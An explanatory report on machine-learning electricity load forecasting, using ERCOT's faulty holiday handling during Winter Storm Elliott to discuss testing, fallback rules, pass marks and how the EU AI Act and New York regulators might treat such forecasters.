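ERCOT runs its main load forecasting models on software from Itron, a vendor whose products forecast about 65% of peak load across nine North American grid operators, according to S&P Global. An upgrade went live on December 6, 2022, 16 days before Winter Storm Elliott reached Texas. The upgrade included improvements for extreme weather and let forecasters choose from any available weather model.

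The new version also changed how the software applied holidays, and ERCOT found that its models subtracted the usual holiday reduction twice as a result. If a holiday lowers load by 5% from an ordinary 70,000 MW, the correct forecast is 66,500 MW, but applying the reduction twice gives 63,175 MW, which is 5% too low. The fault would not affect forecasts for days with no holiday effect. The upgrade came after Thanksgiving, so Christmas was the first major holiday the new version forecast in real use.

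Staff discovered the problem in the days before the storm because the forecasts for December 23 and 24 were "obviously too low". They switched to backup forecasts from outside vendors. These were also too low, though ERCOT judged them better than forecasts that counted the holiday twice. Calvin Opheim, an ERCOT forecaster, said the General Electric backup system could use only one weather provider and had larger errors than the Itron models would have had if operational.

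The weather forecasts were also wrong, and the cold front reached the major cities several hours early. ERCOT's *Review of Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) also mentions a lack of data from similarly cold periods without load shedding. ERCOT's later report attributes the forecast errors primarily to the upgrade but does not measure how much each cause contributed.

The forecasts for the weekend mornings changed a great deal as the storm approached:

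| Forecast made on | For the hour ending 08:00, December 24 | For the hour ending 08:00, December 25 |
|---|---|---|
| December 20 | 63,400 MW (−3.3%) | 47,961 MW (−21.2%) |
| December 21 | 62,479 MW (−4.7%) | 50,523 MW (−17.0%) |
| December 22 | 64,034 MW (−2.3%) | 56,804 MW (−6.7%) |
| December 23 | 64,614 MW (−1.5%) | 59,128 MW (−2.9%) |
| December 24 | | 58,262 MW (−4.3%) |
| Actual load | 65,570 MW | 60,870 MW |

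The forecast for Christmas morning rose by more than 6,000 MW between December 21 and 22. Switching away from a model that counted Christmas twice could have caused this increase. But the weather forecasts were also changing from run to run, and ERCOT does not say when the switch happened.

ERCOT had enough spare capacity to absorb the forecast errors, which could have been much more serious with less. Its main measure of operating reserve never fell below 4,052 MW, above the 2,300 MW at which it declares a level 1 emergency. Large flexible users, such as Bitcoin mines, cut their consumption from 1,530 to 130 MW at the peak. On the morning of December 23, ERCOT also called on up to 3,222 MW of offline reserve because it expected load to rise faster than the available plants could increase their output.

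Frank Monforte, Itron's director of forecasting solutions, told S&P Global, "This was not an issue with the software." He said ERCOT had not had a chance to test the enhancements thoroughly, so it chose to use other forecasts. General Electric said it was confident in its own software and was helping ERCOT configure it properly.

The two accounts of the upgrade could both be true. ERCOT had built its own models on Itron's software. If those models already lowered the forecast for holidays and the new version lowered it again, each part could have worked as designed while the combination failed. The public accounts do not establish whether this happened, but both suggest that the upgrade was not tested adequately before it went live.

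As corrective actions, ERCOT planned to buy a new external load forecast, develop models specifically for extreme cold, obtain more weather models, and add holidays and other unusual conditions to its tests of software upgrades.

### What a test of the model alone would miss

A published accuracy figure usually describes one version of a model, tested on complete data that researchers have cleaned. ERCOT's old version could have passed such a test easily, but the result would not have applied to the upgrade. Even a year-long test of the new version might not have raised concern. If the holiday fault added five percentage points of error on ten days a year, the annual MAPE would rise by only 0.14 points.

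Backup forecasts need their own tests, particularly on days when the main model is likely to fail. Suppose the main forecast fails on 1% of days and the backup is poor on 5%. If the failures are independent, both happen on the same day about once every five and a half years. If the backup is poor on half of the days when the main forecast fails, perhaps because both models lack data on severe cold, both fail together almost twice a year. Using a separate vendor for the backup helps little if its model relies on the same weather forecast or was trained on the same few mild winters.

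Data feeds can fail even when the model works correctly. If a weather feed gets stuck at 85°F after the temperature forecast has risen to 90°F, a model that adds 2,600 MW of load per degree, PJM's hot-day rate, will under-forecast load by 13,000 MW. Software can check for values that have stopped changing or that differ sharply between two providers.

Such checks can also reject accurate data. A filter that discarded any 12-hour temperature drop larger than PJM's previous record would have thrown out accurate readings during Elliott, when they were most important to the forecast. It would be safer to alert a forecaster and keep the value until someone has checked it.

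Load shedding also distorts the records used for training. During Winter Storm Uri in 2021, ERCOT's metered hourly load peaked at 69,812 MW, about 9% below the 76,819 MW peak in its backcast, an estimate of what load would have been without shedding.

Walter and colleagues also warn of data poisoning, in which an attacker alters training data to make a model less accurate. An attacker who got in through a weak password could do the same kind of damage. Small changes to old load records might be harder to notice than a sudden false reading, because they would affect the forecast only after the model was next retrained.

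Models also need staff to look after them. PJM's researchers found that gradient boosting forecast some of the power flows between PJM and its neighbors exceptionally well. They planned to put it into use, but PJM dropped the project because it had no dedicated staff to evaluate and maintain the model. Walter and colleagues add that it can be hard to decide when to retrain a slowly declining model or replace it with a backup.

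### Whether EU law treats a load forecaster as a safety component

The European Union's AI Act attaches extensive duties to "high-risk" AI systems, including those intended as safety components in the supply of electricity. As published in 2024, the Act defines a safety component as one that fulfills a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. Recital 55, an explanatory passage, describes safety components more narrowly, as systems that directly protect critical infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure can function without.

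The case for including a load forecaster is strongest under the broader definition. A large under-forecast can leave too few plants running, and a resulting power cut can endanger people who depend on heating or medical equipment. But the effect is usually indirect, because operators have reserve and other protections. Judging by PJM's figures from Elliott, its forecast error alone would almost certainly not have caused an emergency.

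The European Commission's 2026 draft examples suggest that it would not classify load forecasting as high-risk. One example is a system that forecasts energy demand to optimize the grid while separate systems handle the core safety functions. Another predicts consumption at transmission, regional or local level and makes recommendations. A third forecasts grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes, under human supervision. The Commission accepts that a fault in this third system could affect grid stability and disrupt supply, but sees no direct link between the system and potential harm.

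Some advisory tools count as high-risk, which makes the line hard to draw. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing on the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, lists a tool that detects anomalies in grid data to help monitor critical functions such as load distribution and grid stability. Yet the Commission says that another anomaly detector, whose findings a human operator checks, lacks a direct safety function. Human review alone cannot explain the difference. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, notes that under the draft a system can be high-risk even with human involvement, because classification depends on its intended purpose.

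Recital 55 gives a stronger reason to exclude ordinary load forecasting. The Commission treats a tool that detects heavy objects on weak bridges as a safety component partly because operators can manage the bridge without it, much as a machine can run without its emergency button. A grid operator cannot schedule plants without some forecast of load, so the forecast is part of normal operation. Oddly, this means that the case for calling a forecast a safety component weakens as the operator depends on it more.

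The exclusion seems reasonable for a forecast that staff review and that a separate reserve backs up, but less convincing if a model's output directly sets the reserve or determines when to cut off customers. MISO already uses machine learning to set part of its reserve requirement. A European operator with a similar system would find it harder to argue that its core safety functions are separate from the model.

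The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The draft also limits this high-risk category to systems used by organizations that a government has designated as critical entities under a separate EU directive. The same forecasting software could therefore be high-risk at one company and not at another. Operators do not have to tell vendors that they have been designated, but they can require compliance in the purchase contract.

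### What the Act would require, and when

If a load forecaster counted as high-risk, the Act would require an appropriate level of accuracy but would not set a maximum error. The duties below come from the 2024 text, and McCann FitzGerald reports that the substantive obligations have not changed. The examples are possible ways to apply these duties to load forecasting.

| Subject | Duty under the Act | Possible application |
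|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Achieve a level suited to the purpose and state the measures used | Publish errors at the daily peak as well as the average |
| Robustness | Withstand errors and faults as far as possible, for example with a backup | Test what happens when weather data are missing |
| Continued learning | Limit the effect of biased outputs on later inputs | Add back load that the operator cut before retraining |
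| Cybersecurity | Protect against manipulated data and models | Control who can change past load records |
| Human oversight | Let people override the system and help them avoid over-reliance | Show the forecaster how far the models disagree |
| Records | Log events automatically and keep the logs for at least six months | Save every forecast and manual change |

The six-month minimum for keeping logs would be too short for a serious investigation of a storm. FERC and NERC presented their findings on Winter Storm Elliott about nine months after the storm, and an operator that kept its logs only for the minimum period could have deleted them by then.

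These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as electricity supply. The EU Council gave final approval to the amendment in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The duties start later, in August 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, which would not normally include a stand-alone load forecaster.

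High-risk systems already in use before December 2, 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those that public authorities use must comply by August 2, 2030. Whether an older load forecaster is exempt could therefore depend on whether a software upgrade counts as a significant change. An upgrade like the one ERCOT installed would be hard to classify, because a small change to the holiday settings had a large effect on the forecast.

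### New York's audit and the records utilities keep

In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry into utilities' use of AI, according to Utility Dive (2026). Utilities must file a complete inventory of their AI uses, along with their policies and procedures. The commission will compare these with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. Its concerns include configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". It also says the extent of AI use at the state's utilities remains unclear.

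The commission's definition of AI includes machine-based systems that make predictions, so it appears to cover machine-learning load forecasts. In this respect, the inquiry is broader than the EU's high-risk category. The inquiry requires disclosure but does not set a required level of accuracy, and the commission has not yet reported any findings. Because the inquiry is addressed to utilities, it may not cover the forecasts of New York's grid operator, which is federally regulated.

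Santee Cooper, the South Carolina utility that had one of the lower forecast errors during Winter Storm Elliott, announced in September 2026 that it was working with Google on a custom forecasting model. Its chief financial officer, Tami Wilson, said a one-degree error in the weather forecast could make the demand forecast wrong by about 100 MW. She said human operators would remain accountable. The utility declined to say which processes it planned to hand to AI agents, which can carry out several steps without supervision.

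Operators can hold people accountable only if they know what happened. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, cites an expert who said most utilities would be unable to retrace what information an AI system had used, what actions it took and why. This is one person's judgment about AI systems in general. It may be less true of load forecasting, where operators have compared forecasts with actual loads for decades.

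A load forecast should also be easier to reconstruct than the work of an AI agent. A trained LSTM normally gives the same output for the same inputs, so an operator can repeat an old forecast if it has saved the right records. These include the model and software versions, the weather data as originally received, each model's forecast, the weights in the blend, and any manual change with its reason. The operator also needs the time of each entry, because a weather forecast corrected at noon could not have influenced a decision made at 10:00.

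It is harder to find out why a neural network produced a particular number, but the operator can change one input at a time and rerun the model. With both software versions and the original inputs, ERCOT could rerun its December 2022 forecasts with each holiday adjustment on and off. That would show how many megawatts the double counting removed, and whether the second reduction came from Itron's software or ERCOT's own models.

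## What evidence would support a claim of safe use

Good records help an operator explain a bad forecast afterwards. The decision to rely on a new model comes earlier, and often rests on a test score. Getting from a low score to a claim of safe use takes several premises, which papers rarely write out:

1. The model's test error is low.
2. The test resembles real operation.
3. A low average error means small misses at critical hours.
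4. Reserves cover those misses.
5. Operators and backup forecasts catch the rest.
6. The model is therefore safe to use.

The argument fails if any one of its premises is false. Even if each of the first five premises independently had a 90% chance of being true, there would be only a 59% chance that all five were true.

| Step | Strongest objection | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
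| Low test error | The score may come from leakage, luck or a weak baseline | New data, with the operator's own forecast as the baseline |
| Realistic test | Researchers had complete data and often observed weather | A live trial beside the existing forecast |
| Small misses at critical hours | A few storms hardly change the average | Storms left out of training, and temperatures beyond the record |
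| Enough reserve | Large under-forecasts and plant failures can come together | Simulated scheduling with errors and outages from the same days |
| Operators and backups | People may notice too late, and the backup may fail in the same weather | Fallback triggers tested on past failures |
| Safe to use | Nobody has defined "safe", and the model may change after the test | Pass marks set in advance and fresh approval after updates |

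A test also needs a definition of a serious miss. One workable choice is a day-ahead under-forecast larger than the reserve held for forecast error plus the capacity the operator can still start in time. With 6,000 MW of reserve and 3,000 MW of quick-starting turbines, an under-forecast of more than 9,000 MW would count as serious.

### Running the new model beside the old one

In a parallel run, the new model receives live data and issues its forecasts by the operational deadline, while the operator keeps scheduling plants with the existing forecast. This tests the first two premises together, because nobody can clean the data afterwards or choose an easier period. Even careful studies of past data leave this step out. Hong and Lee retrained their models on California's load as time advanced, but acknowledge that they did not test the models with streaming data or connect them to grid management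 systems. Abubakkar and colleagues describe an operator who gets a warning 24 hours before a cold front, but their model forecasts only the next hour.

Australia has a detailed public procedure for such a trial, though it covers wind and solar output instead of load. Owners of wind and solar farms can replace the market operator's five-minute-ahead forecast of their output with their own. Under AEMO's *Semi-Scheduled Generation Dispatch Self-Forecast* (2023), the operator first collects the owner's forecasts without using them, then applies these tests:

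| Requirement | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Length of trial | At least eight full weeks, with a window of up to 16 if the forecast fails |
| Delivery | On time in at least 95% of five-minute intervals |
| Usable data | At least 60% of intervals |
| Mean absolute error | No higher than that of AEMO's forecast |
| Root mean square error | No higher than that of AEMO's forecast |

For solar farms, AEMO leaves out most of the night, when a forecast of zero would nearly always be right.

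Eight weeks contain 16,128 five-minute intervals but only 56 daily peaks, so a day-ahead load forecast needs a much longer trial, preferably a full year. Even a year may not include a severe storm. A parallel run also doesn't test the fifth premise, because nobody acts on the new forecast and the operator doesn't learn whether dispatchers would spot its mistakes.

Hydro-Québec, which runs the grid in Quebec, kept its older forecasting models running after it put deep neural networks into daily use in October 2023. According to Thomas, in *Redefining load forecasting and management*, the company first tried a simple neural network on a single substation in 2018 and did five years of research before the switch. Staff still compare the old and new forecasts and step in when they differ widely.

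### Holding out whole storms

A model can pass a year-long trial and still under-forecast load during the next severe storm. Hong and Lee found that their average error was only 3.4% larger in hours above 30°C, but the largest errors were more common at extreme temperatures. Even an average for hot weather alone can therefore hide the largest errors.

To hold out a storm, a developer removes the entire event from the training data, along with several days on either side. The model then forecasts load during the storm using the weather forecasts available at the time. Removing only single hours or days is not enough, because the model would still learn from the rest of the storm how load responds to the cold.

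The most realistic test trains the model only on data from before each storm, but this leaves few storms to test. Developers can test more storms by holding out each one in turn and training on all other years, including later ones. This is a reasonable way to see how a model responds to unfamiliar cold, though it uses training data that would not have been available at the time.

Published load studies seldom do either in full. Abubakkar and colleagues come fairly close, since their test period includes three extreme weather events that came after the training data. But the training data include Winter Storm Uri. A stronger test would remove February 2021, retrain the model and have it forecast that storm. The developers would have to score the forecast against ERCOT's estimate of load without shedding, because the metered load leaves out the demand of customers without power.

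Hu and colleagues picked their extreme days individually, so a four-day storm might contribute only one day. An operator needs results for the whole event, including the overnight hours and the second morning.

PJM could have run a test of this kind before Winter Storm Elliott. Its training data began in 2019, so they did not include the cold of January 30, 2014. Running the models on that day's weather, with an allowance for changes in load since 2014, might have revealed the under-forecasting years earlier.

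### How many storms are enough

Suppose a model has a chance p of a serious miss in any one storm. If storms are independent, its chance of getting through n of them without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that the record cannot rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model forecasts ten storms without a serious miss, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 26%. Bringing that limit below 5% takes 59 storms with no serious misses, or 93 storms with one.

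| Storms tested | Upper limit with no serious miss | Upper limit with one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 59 | just under 5% | 8% |
| 93 | 3% | just under 5% |

Counting each hour or day as a separate test would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Winter Storm Elliott alone produced two under-forecast peaks at PJM and others at MISO and ERCOT, so these peaks are not independent evidence. Testing the same method on distant grids in different storms adds independent evidence about the method, but each grid's trained model can still have its own faults.

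### Temperatures beyond the record

Since real storms are scarce, developers can also test the model on made-up weather that is more extreme. They take a very cold day, lower its temperatures one degree at a time and rerun the model. The forecast load should keep rising rather than level off just past the coldest day in the training data. Baste and colleagues' river models failed a similar test when impossible amounts of rain no longer raised the predicted flow.

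The difficulty is knowing how much the load should rise. LF Energy, an open-source software group for the power industry, describes Hydro-Québec's "banana curve", in which load climbs in both cold and hot weather. It adds that more frequent extreme weather is distorting the curve. Abubakkar and colleagues give a formula for Texas. Below 18.5°C, with temperature T in degrees Celsius, normal load in megawatts is:

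D(T) = 47.2T² − 1,560.6T + 51,230

At −14.2°C, the lowest temperature in their data, the formula gives about 82,900 MW. At −19.2°C, five degrees colder, it gives about 98,600 MW, a rise of 15,700 MW. A model that added only 3,000 MW over those five degrees would be worth examining more closely.

The formula is too crude to serve as an exact target, though. A second parabola, used for warm weather, gives about 95,600 MW at 43.1°C, the highest temperature in the data, but the highest load in the data is 85,435 MW. The cold-weather estimate of 82,900 MW also looks too high, since it is about 6,000 MW above ERCOT's estimate of peak demand during Uri. Developers can use such a curve to check the direction and rough size of a model's response to temperature, but a model whose forecasts differ from it by several thousand megawatts could well be right.

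The altered inputs must also be consistent with each other. Hong and Lee found that California's load followed temperature most closely with a three-hour delay, so the cold has to begin some hours before the peak. If the artificial cold has lasted for days, the past loads in the model's input window should be higher too. Otherwise the model receives a freezing forecast alongside the loads of a mild week, a combination that occurs only when a front arrives suddenly.

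Inputs other than temperature are also worth changing. EPRI, a U.S. electricity research institute, notes in its *Load Forecasting Initiative* that wildfire smoke can affect sunlight and temperature hundreds of miles downwind. Less rooftop solar output raises the load on the grid, while cooler air reduces the use of air conditioning. A test that changed only the temperature would show load falling and leave out the effect of lost solar power. Developers can also move a past cold snap to a holiday or an ordinary Tuesday, as PJM does in its long-term adequacy studies.

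### Simulating the choice of plants

A forecast error becomes a shortage only if the operator runs out of ways to cover it, and a simulation can test this directly. *Value-Oriented Forecast Combinations for Unit Commitment* (2025) sets out the two stages. A program first chooses plants using the day-ahead forecast. Closer to delivery, a second program has to work with those plants and the updated demand and renewable output. To test a load model, an operator could:

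1. Take a past day and the forecast the model would have issued for it.
2. Choose plants using that forecast and the normal reserve rules.
3. Replace the forecast with the actual load and remove the plants that failed that day.
4. Let the program start only those plants that could still start in time.
5. Record the cost, any shortage of reserve and any unserved energy, meaning demand that the plants could not meet.
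6. Repeat the same days with the existing forecast.

Using errors and outages from the same day preserves the link between them in severe cold.

The forecast error assumed in a simulation can determine its result. *Fast Relax-and-Round Unit Commitment with Sub-hourly Mechanical and Ramp Constraints* (2026) simulates 924 generators over the days around PJM's peak of 160,200 MW on June 23, 2025. It sets the standard deviation of the demand forecast at 1,000 MW, only 0.6% of the peak. That may be adequate for the study's purpose of choosing plants faster. In a reliability test, however, PJM's 9,000 MW under-forecast during Winter Storm Elliott would be a nine-standard-deviation event and would almost never occur in the simulation.

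The dispatch method also affects the results. *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark* (2026) compares several ways of choosing which plants to run on 100 test cases. The same conventionally optimized schedule had a cost score of 1.090 when the dispatch program looked ahead, and 1.130 when it spread load across all the running plants. The simpler method also left an average of 459 MWh unserved per case, although there was enough capacity. These differences were as large as those between the scheduling methods. An operator comparing two forecasts should therefore use its real dispatch rules for both.

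The benchmark's cost score excludes unserved energy, which can make a risky schedule look cheap. Suppose a new forecast saves $400,000 a day over 100 winter days, or $40 million in total, but leaves 2,000 MWh unserved on one of them. The shortage costs $20 million if the operator values unserved energy at $10,000 per MWh and $60 million at $30,000 per MWh, so the new forecast looks better only at the lower value. Reporting the cost and the unserved energy separately lets regulators see this tradeoff.

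Market prices are a poor substitute for the value of reliability. Hong and Lee found that yearly average price differences in California could even favor planning for less than the median load. They therefore add an explicit premium for reliability, which others can inspect and dispute.

### Setting pass marks in advance

Developers who choose their criteria after seeing the results can nearly always find one that their model meets. An operator can prevent this by publishing its criteria before the trial. Neither NERC's standards nor the EU AI Act sets a maximum forecast error, so the figures below are illustrative.

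| Measure | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|
| MAPE over a full year | No higher than the existing forecast's |
| Bias at the daily peak | Between −0.5% and +0.5% |
| Under-forecasts above 5% | No more than the existing forecast had on the same days |
| Held-out storms | No serious miss that the existing forecast avoided |
| Delivery | On time for 99.9% of hourly forecasts, or about nine late a year |
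| Simulated choice of plants | No more unserved energy, and no more than 1% extra cost |

The limit on bias is included because people may skew their forecasts as far as the tests allow. WattClarity's *Delving deeper into dispatch availability self-forecasting performance*, an analysis of the Australian scheme, reports that some owners appeared to deliberately forecast high or low at times to reduce their share of the cost of controlling frequency. AEMO's tests don't limit bias separately, so a skewed forecast can pass if its overall error is low enough.

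The same analysis shows that it is hard to predict how strict a pass mark will be. AEMO had improved its own forecasts by more than 10%, which raised the standard owners had to meet. WattClarity expected a surge of failures when AEMO resumed blocking forecasts that failed, but there was no surge.

Writing a limit into a model's training does not ensure that the model meets it, so the operator has to check this on new data. Hong and Lee's loss function penalized any average over-forecast above a set budget, which was zero by default. Three of the four models they retrained with it still over-forecast on average, by 456 to 2,027 MW.

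### When to fall back on another forecast

Besides a skilled dispatcher and a second model, the fifth premise requires someone to decide beforehand what will trigger a change of forecast. In the Australian scheme, AEMO rechecks each owner's forecast every week, using data from the previous one, four and eight weeks. If the forecast fails over all the periods with enough data, AEMO stops using it and returns to its own. The control room can also block a forecast immediately if a gross error threatens the market or the power system.

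A forecast that passes in any one of the three periods stays in use, or comes back if AEMO had blocked it. This lets an owner who has fixed a model return quickly, but it also lets a forecast pass on one good week despite two poor months. That would be too lenient for a day-ahead load forecast, because a week has only seven daily peaks and a poor model could easily pass by luck.

Different faults also become visible at different times:

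| Trigger | When the operator can see it | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or frozen weather data | Within minutes | Switch to another provider |
| Forecast weather outside the training range | Days ahead | Hold more reserve and have a forecaster review the load |
| Two models more than 3% apart | When the forecasts arrive | Review both before the market deadline |
| Load 3% above forecast for two hours | The same day | Raise the forecast for later hours and start quick plants |
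| Average error rising for several weeks | After weeks | Retrain the model or give it less weight |

For storms, the second trigger is the most valuable because it works before any error occurs. Walter and colleagues call the slow decline in the last row "model degradation". They warn that alarms and dashboards help only when staff are available to respond. In one PJM project, software that looked for anomalies in local loads showed a storm moving across an area but gave no guidance on what to do, so PJM ended the project. Each trigger therefore needs a named response and someone on shift who can carry it out.

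Falling back on the older model is not always safer. During a heat wave on May 22, 2024, the older of Hydro-Québec's two legacy models predicted the usual drop in load, but load did not drop, and an operator had to correct the forecast by 1,500 MW. Thomas reports that the neural networks had correctly predicted no drop. A rule that chose the legacy model whenever it disagreed with the neural networks would have picked the worse forecast. Disagreement is a good reason for a person to check the forecasts, but it doesn't show which model is wrong.

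A new model can also enter service with the old system as a backup. Transpower's *Evaluating options to improve the system operator load forecast* considers feeding an outside forecast into New Zealand's existing interface and keeping the current tool as a backup, to reduce concerns about security and reliability.

### Fresh approval after each update

This evidence applies only to the version the operator tested. A new holiday setting, software release or weather provider can change the forecast as much as a new neural network can. EPRI describes AI weather models as an emerging alternative to the physics-based ones that utilities use. Switching to one would change a load model's inputs even if the load model's weights stayed the same. The load model might also have learned to correct systematic errors that only the old weather forecasts had.

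AEMO assigns an identification number to each of an owner's forecasting models, but it approves and rechecks the owner's overall forecast, not each model separately. It expects owners to test new models before submitting them. This is workable for a single wind farm, where a bad forecast affects a small share of supply, but an error in the load forecast for a whole region has far larger consequences.

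A year-long trial after every change would be impractical, especially for a model that retrains every month. The operator could instead approve the retraining procedure once, after testing it by repeating it at each past date. Each routine retraining would then have to pass a fixed set of replays, including past storms, each major holiday and a missing weather feed. These replays should expose a fault like ERCOT's double holiday reduction within an afternoon. A new type of network, or a change in what the forecast controls, would still need a new parallel run.

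### Existing methods fail too

Supporters of new models can fairly reply that nobody held the current forecasts to these standards. PJM's existing system under-forecast both of Elliott's peaks by more than 6%, and Hydro-Québec's legacy model needed a large correction on an unusual spring day. Sylvain Clermont, lead author of a United Nations case study on Hydro-Québec, told Thomas that both kinds of model are accurate on a typical day, but the older models' bad days are becoming worse and more frequent. Since the operator has to use some forecast, the practical question is whether the new one is better than the existing one.

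Comparing two models also takes fewer storms. Suppose the new model has the smaller under-forecast in nine out of ten independent storms. If the two models were equally good, the new one would do at least that well only about 1% of the time. Ten storms can therefore give strong evidence that one model is better, but they cannot show that either has a low rate of serious misses.

A new model has to be compared with everything the operator does now, including manual changes. Hydro-Québec's operator corrected the legacy forecast on May 22, so the neural networks' forecasts for that day should be compared with the corrected version. The existing forecast may also use AI already. ISO New England relies on neural networks, as Zheng describes, so a new LSTM there would have to do better than the current network combined with the judgment of staff who know how it tends to behave.

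A single event is weak evidence for or against safe use. Hong and Lee cite an analysis of the July 2024 heat wave in which a commercial forecast had a MAPE of 2.65%, compared with 4.55% for California's grid operator, whose peak forecast was off by 3,211 MW. The comparison is fairer than many because both forecasts covered the same nine days, but it covers only one heat wave and provides little evidence about winter performance.

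A new forecast can be more accurate than the current one and still not be safe. If the current model makes serious errors in 20% of storms and the new one in 10%, the operator should prefer the new model but still plan for serious errors in 10% of storms.

### The cost of waiting for proof

Requiring 59 severe storms without a serious miss would keep that better model out of use, because it would have only a 0.2% chance of passing. Even a model that misses one storm in 100 would fail 45% of the time. At two severe storms a year, the test would take about 30 years, and the existing model would have about six more serious misses in that time than the new one. By the end, the earliest storms would also come from a period with different heating systems, a different number of data centers and much less rooftop solar.

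Strict proof is most important when an operator would rely on a single model, because one serious forecast error can cut off power to hundreds of thousands of people. An operator that blends several forecasts can limit this risk by giving a new model a small weight at first. If the new model has a weight of 20% and its forecast is 10,000 MW lower than the others, the blend is only 2,000 MW lower than it would be without that model. Holding 2,000 MW of extra reserve in severe weather would cover the difference until the model has been tested in more storms.

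The operator could raise the model's weight after each winter in which it meets its pass marks, and lower it after a serious miss. The operator would gain some of the model's benefit on ordinary days from the start. Until the model has been through a real storm, the evidence for relying on it in extreme cold would come mainly from replays and simulations, so the extra reserve should stay in place even if its average accuracy in the first year is excellent.
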